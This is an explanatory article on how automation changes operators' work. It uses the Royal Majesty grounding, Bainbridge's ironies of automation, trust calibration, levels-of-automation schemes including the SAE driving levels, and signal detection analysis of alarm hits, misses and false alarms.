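# How different types of automation change what operators must do, and how to design for each type

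## What changes for a person when a task is automated

Automation is a device or program that does a function a person did or could do. It ranges from antilock brakes, which adjust brake pressure within milliseconds, to planning software that companies consult over months or years. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, focus mainly on the operator, the person who is still responsible for the outcome of a task that automation does in part or in whole. On a ship under autopilot, the operator is the officer of the watch, who enters a route, watches the instruments and takes the helm if something goes wrong. This kind of work is called supervisory control. The operator sets goals for the automation, watches it and steps in when necessary, instead of controlling the process directly.

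A helmsman steering by hand turns the wheel, sees the bow swing and corrects, and he learns something from each correction about how the ship handles in that wind. An officer watching an autopilot sees the bow swing without having caused it. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design* (2009), argue that this separation of seeing from acting can weaken the operator's mental model, a working knowledge of how the parts of a system affect one another, until the operator can no longer predict or control the system well. They grant that automation is often beneficial. Cargo ships and tankers, for example, can sail with 8 to 12 crew, where four decades earlier they needed 30 to 40. But they claim that people matter more as automation grows more powerful. A later version of the chapter, *Design for Human-Automation and Human-Autonomous Systems*, says more cautiously that this "often"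 happens, and lists the added work as supervision, maintenance, software upgrades and coordination between automated systems.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. She was about 17 miles from where her officers thought she was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the trouble began about 52 minutes out of port, when the GPS receiver's antenna cable came loose at its connection.

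Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one plus speed and heading. The estimate left out the wind and the sea, which pushed the ship steadily west-southwest. Lee and Seppelt write that the crew followed the electronic chart for over 24 hours without noticing. The NTSB gives more than 34 hours, roughly the length of the whole passage, but according to the times in the ship's log, the ship ran aground a little over 33 hours after the final loss of signal.

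Several devices could have revealed the fault. The receiver chirped for one second, then showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" in small characters on a screen in the chart room, behind the console where the officer sat. It also marked its position data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark. The autopilot also had an alarm that would sound if the receiver's position and the autopilot's independent dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the cable failed, both positions came from dead reckoning with the same compass and speed inputs, so they stayed close together as they drifted away from the ship's real position, and the alarm did not sound. The map on the radar display showed the ship on her track until she reached the shoal.

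The officers checked the ship's position every hour by plotting it on a paper chart, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the paper chart could only agree with the electronic one. The ship's second receiver, which used land-based radio stations (Loran-C), showed the correct position when the ship grounded, and the NTSB found that nobody had deliberately compared the two receivers. The chief officer picked up a buoy on radar at about the expected time, bearing and distance, and took it for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles to the west. The second officer, who relieved him, never found the next buoy but told the master that he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported red lights to port and then blue and white water dead ahead, he acknowledged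 the reports but took no action.

### Changed feedback, changed tasks and the operator's response

Lee and Seppelt trace such failures to changes in the feedback operators receive, changes in their tasks, and how operators respond to both.

Automation can remove feedback. A lane-keeping system may take away the forces a driver feels in the steering wheel, though the driver can still see the road. When paper mills moved their operators from the plant floor to control rooms, the operators lost the vibrations, sounds and smells that many of them had used to judge the process. The change was subtler on the *Royal Majesty*, where the officers had a better display than their predecessors. It combined several sources into one position on a map, which made it easy to read, but it did not show how good the underlying data were.

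The officers' tasks changed too. Instead of working out the ship's position, they had to verify that equipment was working it out correctly, which requires knowing how the equipment fails. The second officer had three weeks of on-the-job training, mostly in routine conditions, and the NTSB concluded that this programme did not prepare officers to recognise malfunctions. Training often lags behind automation in this way. Lee and Seppelt cite a US Coast Guard examination for radar operators in which 75% of the items tested skills that newer radar had already automated. The newer radar let one officer follow more ships, which made interpretation, such as applying the rules of the road at sea, more important, but few of the examination's questions tested this. Automation can also remove work that nobody had written down as a task. For example, mariners plotting on paper charts check each other's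 work and share their doubts, and this check is lost when plotting is automatic.

Operators then adapt to the automation. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had seen brief episodes of GPS trouble before, which they called "chopping", when the map jumped about and the autopilot's alarm usually sounded. They came to treat the alarm as the sign of bad GPS data, although it was meant as a backup to the letters on the receiver. When no alarm came, they had no reason to suspect a problem. Drivers adapt too. Antilock brakes make it easier to keep control in an emergency stop, but Lee and Seppelt report that drivers of cars with these brakes tend to go faster and follow more closely, which cancels part of the safety benefit.

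These effects reinforce each other. A poorly trained operator stops monitoring closely, comes to rely too much on the automation, practises less and then monitors even less well. It is debatable how much this cycle contributed to the grounding. The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's training and the design of the bridge system as probable causes, but it also named the second officer's failure to act on what he was told, and it judged that ordinary good watchkeeping near land would have prevented the accident. Bad interface design also doesn't fully explain why an officer reported a buoy he had not seen. Still, it is hard to blame one man's character when four officers, including the master, missed the same fault over at least four changes of watch.

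### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the officers' predicament twelve years earlier, writing mainly about chemical plants and similar industries. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) starts from a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and wants to eliminate him. But designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems, and they still leave the operator the tasks that the designer "cannot think how to automate". The operator's job is then an arbitrary collection of leftover tasks that nobody planned as a job and that may come with little support.

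After a task is automated, the operator still has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, but the operator gets little practice while the automation does the task. Bainbridge describes how an experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting with few actions, so that the output shifts quickly and smoothly, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may now perform like the novice. By the time he takes over, something has usually gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this.

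Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve the problem either, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". This fits what happened on the *Royal Majesty*, where the officers plotted hourly positions by copying coordinates from a screen that also displayed the warning letters. Even an attentive operator cannot verify a computer's decisions as they happen if it makes them faster than a person can and weighs more factors. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and the company may have installed the computer because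 human judgement was not good enough.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by scattered evidence, and the half-hour limit on sustained attention comes from tasks in which much less happens than on a ship's bridge. The paper's scope is also narrower than its reputation suggests. She criticizes designs that automate normal running and keep a person for abnormal conditions. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she recommends a fully automatic response with no human role. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says nobody should build the plant. Where people do have to take over, she expects the most reliable systems to need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least experience of trouble.

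### Workload and clumsy automation

Workload is the demand that tasks make on a person's limited attention and effort. Automation is often meant to reduce workload, but it may do so only partly. Wiener observed in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that airliner cockpits of the 1980s reduced visible physical work but demanded a great deal of planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring.

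The timing of an operator's workload matters as much as the total. Lee and Seppelt use "clumsy automation", a term they credit to Wiener (1989), for automation that makes easy periods easier and hard periods harder. The standard example is the flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along a programmed route. It reduces pilots' work in level cruise, when they already have little to do, but adds to it before landing, when they have to program the computer while handling procedures and radio calls. The same thing can happen to a ship's crew over days. Automation reduces the work of an ocean crossing, the shipping company cuts the crew to match, and the smaller crew then has to do all the work of entering port.

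Operators can make this worse by overriding automation when it would help most. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that people let a computer handle most of the assignment when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. In research she reviews, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand, but performance in a complex cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. So automation can relieve people when they are busiest, if setting it up takes less time than it saves.

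### Situation awareness and trust

Situation awareness means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding them and anticipating what comes next. The NTSB took its definition from the researcher Mica Endsley and cited studies in which awareness declined when operations became automated. An operator who has lost touch with a process because automation runs it is out of the loop. The *Royal Majesty*'s second officer heard about the red lights but failed to understand them, because the map showed the ship in the traffic lanes, where the lights made no sense.

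He prefers the map to the lookouts because he trusts it more. Researchers in this field define trust as an attitude, the expectation that automation will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust calibration is how closely that attitude matches what the automation can do. A person can trust automation more than its capabilities warrant (overtrust) or less (distrust). People tend to use automation they trust and reject automation they don't, but trust only partly explains their choice. In one study that Lee and Seppelt cite, the difference between people's trust in a route-planning aid and their confidence in themselves best predicted whether they used it.

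Trust generally rises while automation works and falls when it fails, but it changes slowly and can stay low long after the automation has recovered. Things that have no bearing on the automation's capability, such as a screen's colours and layout, also affect trust.

A 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See distinguished three kinds of information on which people can base their trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and what they meant it for. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had plenty of information about performance, because the ship had navigated by GPS for three years and, apart from the chopping, it had served them well. They knew much less about process. The NTSB thought they probably did not know the limits of the position alarm. Without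 that knowledge, they could not tell from the GPS's long good record when that record no longer applied.

People who work with newer systems ask for the same kinds of information. *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) describes interviews with 21 pathologists who used a deep neural network to help diagnose prostate cancer. The pathologists needed to learn the network's strengths and limitations to use it effectively, and they wanted to know its design objective and training data. Interviews can't establish whether having this information improves their diagnoses.

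### Why "automation" is too coarse a category

The *Royal Majesty*'s bridge had several kinds of automation, and they needed different fixes. The GPS receiver supplied positions. The officer's console needed to show clearly when the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, and the receiver's alarm needed to keep sounding until somebody silenced it. The map needed to show the quality of its data. The autopilot, which steered the ship, needed to compare positions from independent receivers. One fix could not replace another, since a better map, for example, would not have corrected the steering.

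Lee and Seppelt point out that automation can highlight, alert, filter, interpret, decide or act, and that the likely problems depend on which of these it does and under what conditions. A driver switches cruise control on or off and has to be ready to drive when it is off. An airline crew manages a network of automatic settings and may rarely use fully manual control, so confusion about which setting is active can be a bigger problem than fading manual skill. The time available for oversight also varies. A manager can spend a week questioning the output of a planning program, but no driver can supervise a brake that adjusts itself within milliseconds, so advice to "keep the operator involved" means something different in each case. Researchers therefore sort automation by which part of the work it takes over, from gathering information to carrying out an action, and by how much of that part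 it leaves to the person.

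## How automation is divided into types

Until the late 1970s, people tended to describe a system as either automated or not. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea machines, proposed a scale of ten levels instead in 1978. The scale describes how a person and a computer share one decision. Later authors usually give it in roughly this form:

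1. The computer offers no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
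8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it.
10. The computer makes every decision and acts without regard to the person.

Suppose a ship's navigation computer calculates routes around a storm. At level 3, it displays a few routes. At level 5, it proposes one and changes course if the officer accepts. At level 6, it changes course after a minute unless the officer cancels. At level 8, it changes course without asking and reports the change only if the officer requests it.

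The step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the operator does nothing. Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation, called the two arrangements management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, the automation acts only when the operator agrees. Under management by exception, it starts activities by itself, and the operator stops any he objects to. If the officer has fallen asleep, a ship managed by consent holds its course into the storm, while one managed by exception turns away. Turning away is better unless the computer's chart is wrong and the new course crosses a shoal. The difference can shrink in practice if the operator approves every request without reading it.

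The scale measures both how much of the decision the computer makes, which varies across levels 2 to 6, and what the person finds out afterwards, which is the only difference among levels 7 to 9. Systems at levels 7 and 9 can therefore do exactly the same work.

### Four stages, each with its own level

The ten levels suit decisions between actions, but they fit poorly with a device like the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver, which supplied a position without recommending an action. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed classifying automation by the stage of the work it takes over and giving each stage its own level.

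Automation that acquires information gathers, highlights or filters data, or sounds an alarm. Automation that analyses information interprets the situation, for example by critiquing a doctor's diagnosis. Automation that selects an action recommends or chooses what to do, and automation that implements an action carries it out. Lee and Seppelt point out that selecting an action requires assumptions about the costs and values of the options, as well as facts about the world. A program that picks a ship's route, unlike one that only forecasts a storm, must include an assumption about how much a day's delay matters, and the ship's officer may not know what that assumption is or agree with it.

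Because each stage has its own level, a system has a profile of levels instead of a single number. A hospital could let a computer diagnose patients by itself and leave the treatment to a doctor, or it could have a doctor make the diagnosis and a computer pick the treatment.

Sheridan's scale and the four-stage model had different purposes. Sheridan wrote in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that his 1978 scale was never supposed to guide design. Parasuraman (2000), in *Designing automation for human use*, presented the four-stage model as an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how far. A designer would judge each option first by its effects on workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then by criteria such as reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Much of the later debate about levels is over whether they can guide these choices.

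Mica Endsley developed levels of automation for use in experiments. MITRE's *Lessons Lost* lists the five that she and Esin Kiris compared in 1995: manual, decision support, consensual AI, monitored AI and full automation. "AI" meant an expert system, which is a program that applies rules taken from human experts. Consensual AI corresponds to Billings's management by consent, and monitored AI to his management by exception.

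In 1999 Endsley and David Kaber divided a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and defined ten levels of automation by whether the person, the computer or both do each. At the sixth level, blended decision making, the person and the computer share the generating and selecting. At the seventh, a rigid system, the computer generates all the options but only the person selects. The seventh level therefore gives the computer more of the generating but less of the selecting, so it is unclear in what sense it is higher than the sixth.

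In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley later separated the choices of which function to automate, how much of it to automate, and when. Timing is included because the level of automation for a given task can change as needs change.

### Degree of automation

Researchers still want to compare how automated systems are, for instance to test whether more automation leaves people less able to cope with failures. They use a rank order called degree of automation, which combines stage and level. One system ranks higher than another if it automates the same stage at a higher level, a later stage at the same level, or a later stage at a higher level.

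These rules leave some pairs of systems unranked. For example, two hospital computers might both monitor patients closely. System A makes the diagnosis by itself but gives no advice on treatment. System B lists possible diagnoses, and then possible treatments, for the doctor to choose from.

| | Acquiring information | Analysing information | Selecting an action | Implementing the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
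| System A | High | High | None | None |
| System B | High | Low | Low | None |

System A has the higher level of analysis, but System B reaches a later stage. Adding up points does not settle which is more automated. With two points for "high" and one for "low", both systems score 4. If action selection counts double, B scores 5 and A scores 4. If "high" is worth four points instead of two, and every stage counts the same, A scores 8 and B scores 6. Choosing between these results would require a measure of how much analysis is equivalent to a given amount of action selection, and no accepted measure exists.

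Degree of automation is therefore a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs but not others. This hasn't been much of a problem for experimenters, because they can choose conditions that the rules do rank. Designers have less freedom, and a hospital choosing between A and B can't use degree of automation to decide.

### The SAE driving levels

The most widely known levels of automation are for road vehicles. SAE International's standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels by who does which part of the driving. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road and responds to hazards. From Level 3 up, the system does all of the driving while it is engaged. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over if the system fails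 or leaves the conditions it was designed for. Level 4 and Level 5 systems can bring the car to a safe stop without such a person. A Level 4 system works only in certain conditions, such as one city in good weather, while a Level 5 system has no such limits.

This edition is still current, but the version published jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is marked for revision.

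A level describes the feature switched on, so one car can move between levels during a trip. It also describes the role the designers intended for the driver, so someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature that keeps a set distance from the car ahead, still has the role of driver. The levels cover only automation that works continuously. SAE International excludes automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance because they intervene for a moment, and warnings because they do no driving. Emergency braking therefore has no SAE level, although it is a clear case of management by exception under Billings's distinction.

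In *Enough Fluff* (2022), William Kaliardos of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows how much the six levels simplify by counting the ways a person and a machine could share the driving. Kaliardos starts with three functions: steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to objects. Each can run normally or in a fallback mode after something goes wrong, which makes six cases. In each case, someone or something must perform the function and judge whether conditions suit it, which makes twelve tasks. Separating decisions from actions makes 24. If a person or a machine could take each of the 24, there would be more than 16 million ways to share the driving. Most would be pointless, but six levels still have to leave out a great deal, and Kaliardos finds no clear rationale for SAE's combinations beyond some progression towards more automation.

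Critics have concentrated on Level 2. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, point out that its definition gives the driver whatever the system does not do. The driver must supervise at all times, judge when using the system is appropriate, and take over the entire task immediately when required. They regard this as the leftover allocation that Bainbridge had criticized, and they note that all five fatal Tesla crashes up to then had involved Level 2 systems. That count is weak evidence against Level 2 itself, because many US states allowed no higher level without formal regulation, so one would expect crashes of highly automated private cars to occur at that level. Their criticism of the definition is harder to rebut, because the definition lists the driver's duties but not how the car will help the driver fulfil them.

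### Dimensions that stage and level leave out

Lee and Seppelt keep the four stages and add several other ways in which automation can differ.

Authority is how strongly automation can affect the system or override others. Autonomy is how far it acts without the operator's knowledge or chance to intervene. Even automation that only handles information can have more or less autonomy. A display that filters data has more autonomy than one that highlights possible targets, because filtering shows the operator only what the automation has selected, while highlighting leaves all the data visible and lets the operator look elsewhere. Lee and Seppelt also rate alarms as fairly autonomous, since an alarm directs the operator's attention to what the automation has picked out.

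One way to classify automation is by its complexity and observability. Complexity is the number of ways its algorithms can behave, and observability is how directly the operator can see what it is doing and why. More complex automation can often do more but is harder to understand, so a person may do worse with it than with a simpler, less capable version. Very complex automation can also change from a tool into an agent, starting actions the operator did not directly command.

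Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, uses a similar contrast to separate AI systems from older automation, but overstates the difference. Xu says AI systems can start actions, adapt and give uncertain results, whereas older machines wait passively for instructions. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver, which contained no AI, switched to dead reckoning without anyone's command. Both old and new systems can take initiative, so it is better treated as a matter of degree.

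Automation can be divided into three types by time scale. Strategic automation, such as a company's planning software, helps set goals and balance values. Tactical automation sets priorities and coordinates tasks. Operational automation, such as antilock brakes, makes moment-to-moment adjustments.

Dependence between agents is how tightly the work of one person or machine is tied to that of another. A car with adaptive cruise control reacts to the car ahead, so a small change in speed can grow into waves that make a whole line of traffic unstable. A designer who tests one car on an empty road won't see this. Interaction with the environment is how much surrounding conditions affect the automation's reliability and behaviour, which in turn affect the operator's view of it.

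The following table describes three systems on all of these dimensions. The first is an insulin pump that adjusts itself using a glucose sensor. Another is an AI coding agent, which takes a written request, then reads, changes and tests software to fulfil it. The entries describe typical products, and individual models differ.

| | Self-adjusting insulin pump | Adaptive cruise control | AI coding agent |
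|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: reads the sensor every few minutes | High: measures speed and distance to the car ahead | High: searches files and error messages |
| Analysing information | High: forecasts glucose | High for the gap ahead, none for other hazards | High: works out what needs to change |
| Selecting an action | High between meals; the user often requests mealtime doses | High for speed, within the driver's settings; none for steering | High within the request |
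| Implementing the action | High: delivers the dose | High for throttle and brakes | High: edits files and runs commands |
| Authority | High: a wrong dose can injure the user | Moderate: brakes within limits, and the driver can override it | Depends on the permissions it has |
| Autonomy | Exception | Exception, once the driver has switched it on | Consent or exception, depending on a setting |
| Complexity | Moderate | Low | High |
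| Observability | Low: a dose takes time to show its effect | Fairly high: the driver sees and feels the car respond | Mixed: a full record may exist but be too long to read |
| Time scale | Operational: minutes | Operational: fractions of a second | Mostly tactical: minutes to hours |
| Dependence between agents | Sensor, pump and the user's own meals and doses | Cars ahead and behind | Other programmers, other agents and the users of the software |
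| Interaction with the environment | Food, exercise, illness | Weather, curves, traffic | Software versions, network access, text from outside |

The pump and the cruise control have similar profiles of stage and level, and both work by exception, but they leave the operator quite different work. A driver can see within seconds that the car is closing on the one ahead and can press the brake. The pump's user cannot take back insulin already delivered, so a useful warning has to come well before any symptoms. The difference comes from observability and how quickly errors show, and neither the ten levels nor the four stages include these factors.

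The coding agent has no fixed position, because its settings determine whether it asks before each command or works until it has finished. Any classification therefore has to describe a system as configured, including its permissions. Authority and environment can change for simpler systems too. The cruise control that Lee and Seppelt use as an example goes into standby when it would have to brake harder than 0.2 g or when the car slows below 20 mph, so the traffic ahead can end its control at short notice.

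### The debate on levels in 2018

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published an issue in which researchers debated whether levels of automation were worth keeping. Kaber, who had helped to develop them, wrote the lead article. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the conceptual criticisms he discussed, including that some levels should never be used and that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. He also questioned how well the levels describe reality, because the models come from theories of how people process information, and operators of complex systems may not behave as those theories suppose. Kaber argued that a level's description is of little use to a designer if researchers can't connect it to what they observe. He still wanted to keep the approach and develop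 finer-grained models.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms and similar plants, argued that adding detail to levels-of-automation models would not fix them. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) re-examines a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that related degree of automation to performance, workload and situation awareness. Only four of the experiments had participants who were not students. The paper lists the correlations for those four, where 1 means that an outcome rises in step with degree of automation, −1 means that it falls in step, and 0 means no relation. For routine performance, the correlation was 1 in a study of airline pilots, −0.82 in a study of military personnel working outside their expertise, and 0 in the other two. For situation awareness, which three of the four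 studies measured, it was 0 in each. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full simulator. Routine performance and workload showed no relation to degree of automation, and situation awareness improved as automation increased, although the theory predicts a decline.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use levels to predict what will happen in a control room. But the zeros are less informative than they look, because the method treats two conditions as equal unless the difference between them is statistically significant. A small experiment can therefore produce a zero even when automation has an effect. Five studies with mixed results mainly show how little evidence there is from experienced operators. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels may predict performance in simple work, which is what most of the 18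 experiments examined.

They also report that people who tried to use levels at work gave them up. An FAA working group found that several airlines had written policies around a fixed hierarchy of automation levels, then dropped it. Pilots could select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, and the combinations did not form a single hierarchy. In oil drilling, a technical group reviewed two sets of levels, including Sheridan and Verplank's, over five or six meetings. When one of its members asked a workshop in 2014 whether anyone found the concept useful, nobody said yes. The workshop is a single anecdote, so it is weaker evidence than the airlines' experience, which came from operations.

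Aircraft regulators work without levels too. Kaliardos explains that FAA specialists examine potentially hundreds of functions before they approve a design, and that categories would hide the details they need. The FAA has proposed newer categories for air taxis and similar aircraft, in which a human is "within", "on" or "over" the loop. A human within the loop always controls the systems directly. A human on the loop supervises actively and can take full control, and a human over the loop acts when the automation calls for it. Kaliardos finds the ends of this scale clear but the middle vague. Alerts, for example, could belong in all three categories.

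Other critics think levels describe the wrong thing. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argued before 2018, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, that most approaches to human-machine cooperation use levels to decide who should do which task, and so miss how the tasks depend on each other. For example, when a driver overtakes using adaptive cruise control, the driver steers and the car controls its speed. "Level 1" conveys only this division of tasks, but to pull out safely, the driver also has to anticipate whether the car will accelerate or brake during the manoeuvre. Two Level 1 cars could differ greatly in how easy they make this.

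In 2020 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued that more automation need not mean less human control. He treated the two as separate dimensions, each of which can be high or low. A phone camera sets focus and exposure automatically, yet the photographer decides what to photograph, sees the likely result in advance and can take another picture. An airbag is also highly automated but gives the person no control when it fires. Shneiderman's argument applies most strongly to a single scale like Sheridan and Verplank's, on which giving the computer more control leaves the person with less. A profile over four stages is somewhat better because it can show that the camera automates exposure and leaves framing to the photographer. But it still cannot show that the photographer can control an automated function, for example by tapping the screen to redirect the automatic focus.

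Defenders of levels make a more modest claim than the one critics attack. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber called levels "handy" and thought researchers should keep the best guidance they had until something could replace it. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. A coarse ranking also lets researchers combine experiments from settings as different as cockpits, power plants and hospital equipment. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the lack of a replacement is no reason to trust a theory that predicts badly. They are right about prediction, but a scheme that predicts badly can still be useful for sorting evidence.

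Canellas and Haga report that Sheridan himself considered the driving levels a key example of levels that do not suit their context. Regulators and industry still use the driving levels because laws and contracts need a small number of named categories. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2026) defined the scope of its training guidance for people who assist driverless cars remotely as support for Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes mandatory Chinese standards that take effect in 2027, one for Level 2 and one for Levels 3 and 4. Under these standards, carmakers bear some legal responsibility for accidents at Levels 3 and 4.

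The driver's work can change even when the automation category that determines liability stays the same. In January 2026, a United Nations meeting in Geneva adopted rules that let some driver assistance systems start a lane change or overtake without the driver's separate approval, according to *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026), a report from the Hungarian motoring site Vezess. In Billings's terms, these manoeuvres move from management by consent to management by exception. Instead of deciding whether to overtake, the driver now has to notice that the car has begun to overtake in time to intervene. The systems legally remain at Level 2, and the driver is still responsible if the manoeuvre causes a crash.

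## Automation that detects and alerts

Automation that only detects and alerts leaves the decision to the operator, but it affects which problems the operator notices in time. It belongs to the stage of acquiring information. A smoke detector sounds an alarm, a radar display highlights ships on a converging course, and a mail program filters out messages it classes as spam. All three separate the few things that need attention from the rest, and they sometimes make mistakes.

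### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which researchers also use to study human perception, sorts the automation's responses into four outcomes. When an event occurs, the automation either alerts the operator (a hit) or stays silent (a miss). When no event occurs, it either alerts the operator anyway (a false alarm) or stays silent (a correct rejection).

How often each outcome occurs depends partly on sensitivity, which is how well the sensors and algorithms can tell an event from normal conditions. It also depends on the threshold, the amount of evidence that triggers an alarm. With a lower threshold, a smoke detector will catch more fires early, but it will also sound more often when someone burns toast. Because changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, reducing both misses and false alarms requires better sensitivity.

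The base rate, meaning how often the event occurs at all, has a large effect on what an alarm is worth. Suppose that a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 periods, and that an alarm detects 95% of faults and sounds falsely in 5% of the periods without one. Over a million periods, the results would be:

| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 950 hits | 49,950 false alarms | 50,900 |
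| Silence | 50 misses | 949,050 correct rejections | 949,100 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms, or about 1.9%, are true. The alarm misses a fault in 50 of the 949,100 periods when it stays silent, or about one in 19,000. It is a good detector by most standards, but an operator who investigates every alarm will find nothing wrong more than 98% of the time, because normal periods far outnumber faults.

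Raising the threshold can still leave most alarms false. The theory usually assumes that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for faults and one for normal periods. Under that assumption, cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would reduce the share of faults detected to about 76%. About 13% of alarms would then be true, and a fault would be present in about one in 4,000 periods without an alarm. Wickens and Colcombe note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that well over half of the alarms from some air traffic control systems may be false.

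### Compliance and reliance

An operator using an alarm therefore has to do two different things. Compliance is acting when the automation signals a problem, and reliance is taking no precautions while it is silent. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers relied on their position alarm when they took its silence as a sign of good GPS data.

The engineer Joachim Meyer proposed this distinction in 2001. A rational operator's compliance would depend only on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance only on the share of silences that are correct. The alarm in the table deserves little compliance and much reliance. Its operator should usually check before taking any action that would do harm if the alarm were false, but has little reason to keep checking for faults while it is silent. If people behave this way, false alarms will reduce only their compliance, and misses will reduce only their reliance.

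Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this prediction with 32 students who did two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while monitoring a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. They pressed a key when the gauge's value left a permitted range, a failure that occurred in 40 of the 80 scored 30-second trials. One group had no help with the gauge, and another had a voice alert that was always right. The other two groups had alerts that were right on only 60% of trials. In the false-alarm group, the alert caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without one. In the miss group, the alert never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told both of these groups which kind of error to expect.

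The miss group's results fit Meyer's distinction. They tracked the ball less accurately than students with the perfect alert because they had to keep looking at the gauge. But when their alert sounded, they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as the students with the perfect alert (0.41 seconds). The false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, presumably because they checked the gauge first, and they detected failures less accurately than students who had no alert at all. They also tracked the ball less accurately than students with the perfect alert while their alert was silent, even though it never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms damage both compliance and reliance, and therefore do more harm than misses.

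The result for compliance is convincing, but the result for reliance has another possible explanation. The false-alarm group's alert sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, so a student who looked at the gauge early was preparing for a check that was almost certain to come. Even someone who fully trusted the alert's silence might sensibly do that. Dixon and colleagues consider this possibility but point out that looking early did not make the students faster. They also suggest that false alarms interrupt people more than misses do, or that people notice false alarms more easily and come to regard the whole system as unreliable. The experiment had eight students in each group, too few to show which explanation is right.

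Other evidence is mixed. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where people looked while flying simulated drones. Frequent false alarms made them look more at the raw gauges and less at their other tasks, which also suggests lower reliance. In an experiment with aids that were 55% to 100% reliable, false alarms mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance, but each also had a smaller effect on the other measure.

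Wickens and Colcombe found that a lower alert threshold could help. Their student pilots did a tracking task while watching a cockpit display of nearby aircraft, with an alert for any that would pass too close. For every 80 aircraft, the alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in one experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in another. The pilots in the second experiment complied less with the alert, but they tracked better and identified conflicts more accurately. This contradicts the result of Dixon and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because their false-alarm group had an alert that was no better at catching failures than the perfect one, so its false alarms brought no benefit. In the cockpit experiments, the false alarms came with fewer misses, as they usually do when a designer lowers a threshold, which gave the pilots more reason to rely on the alert's silence.

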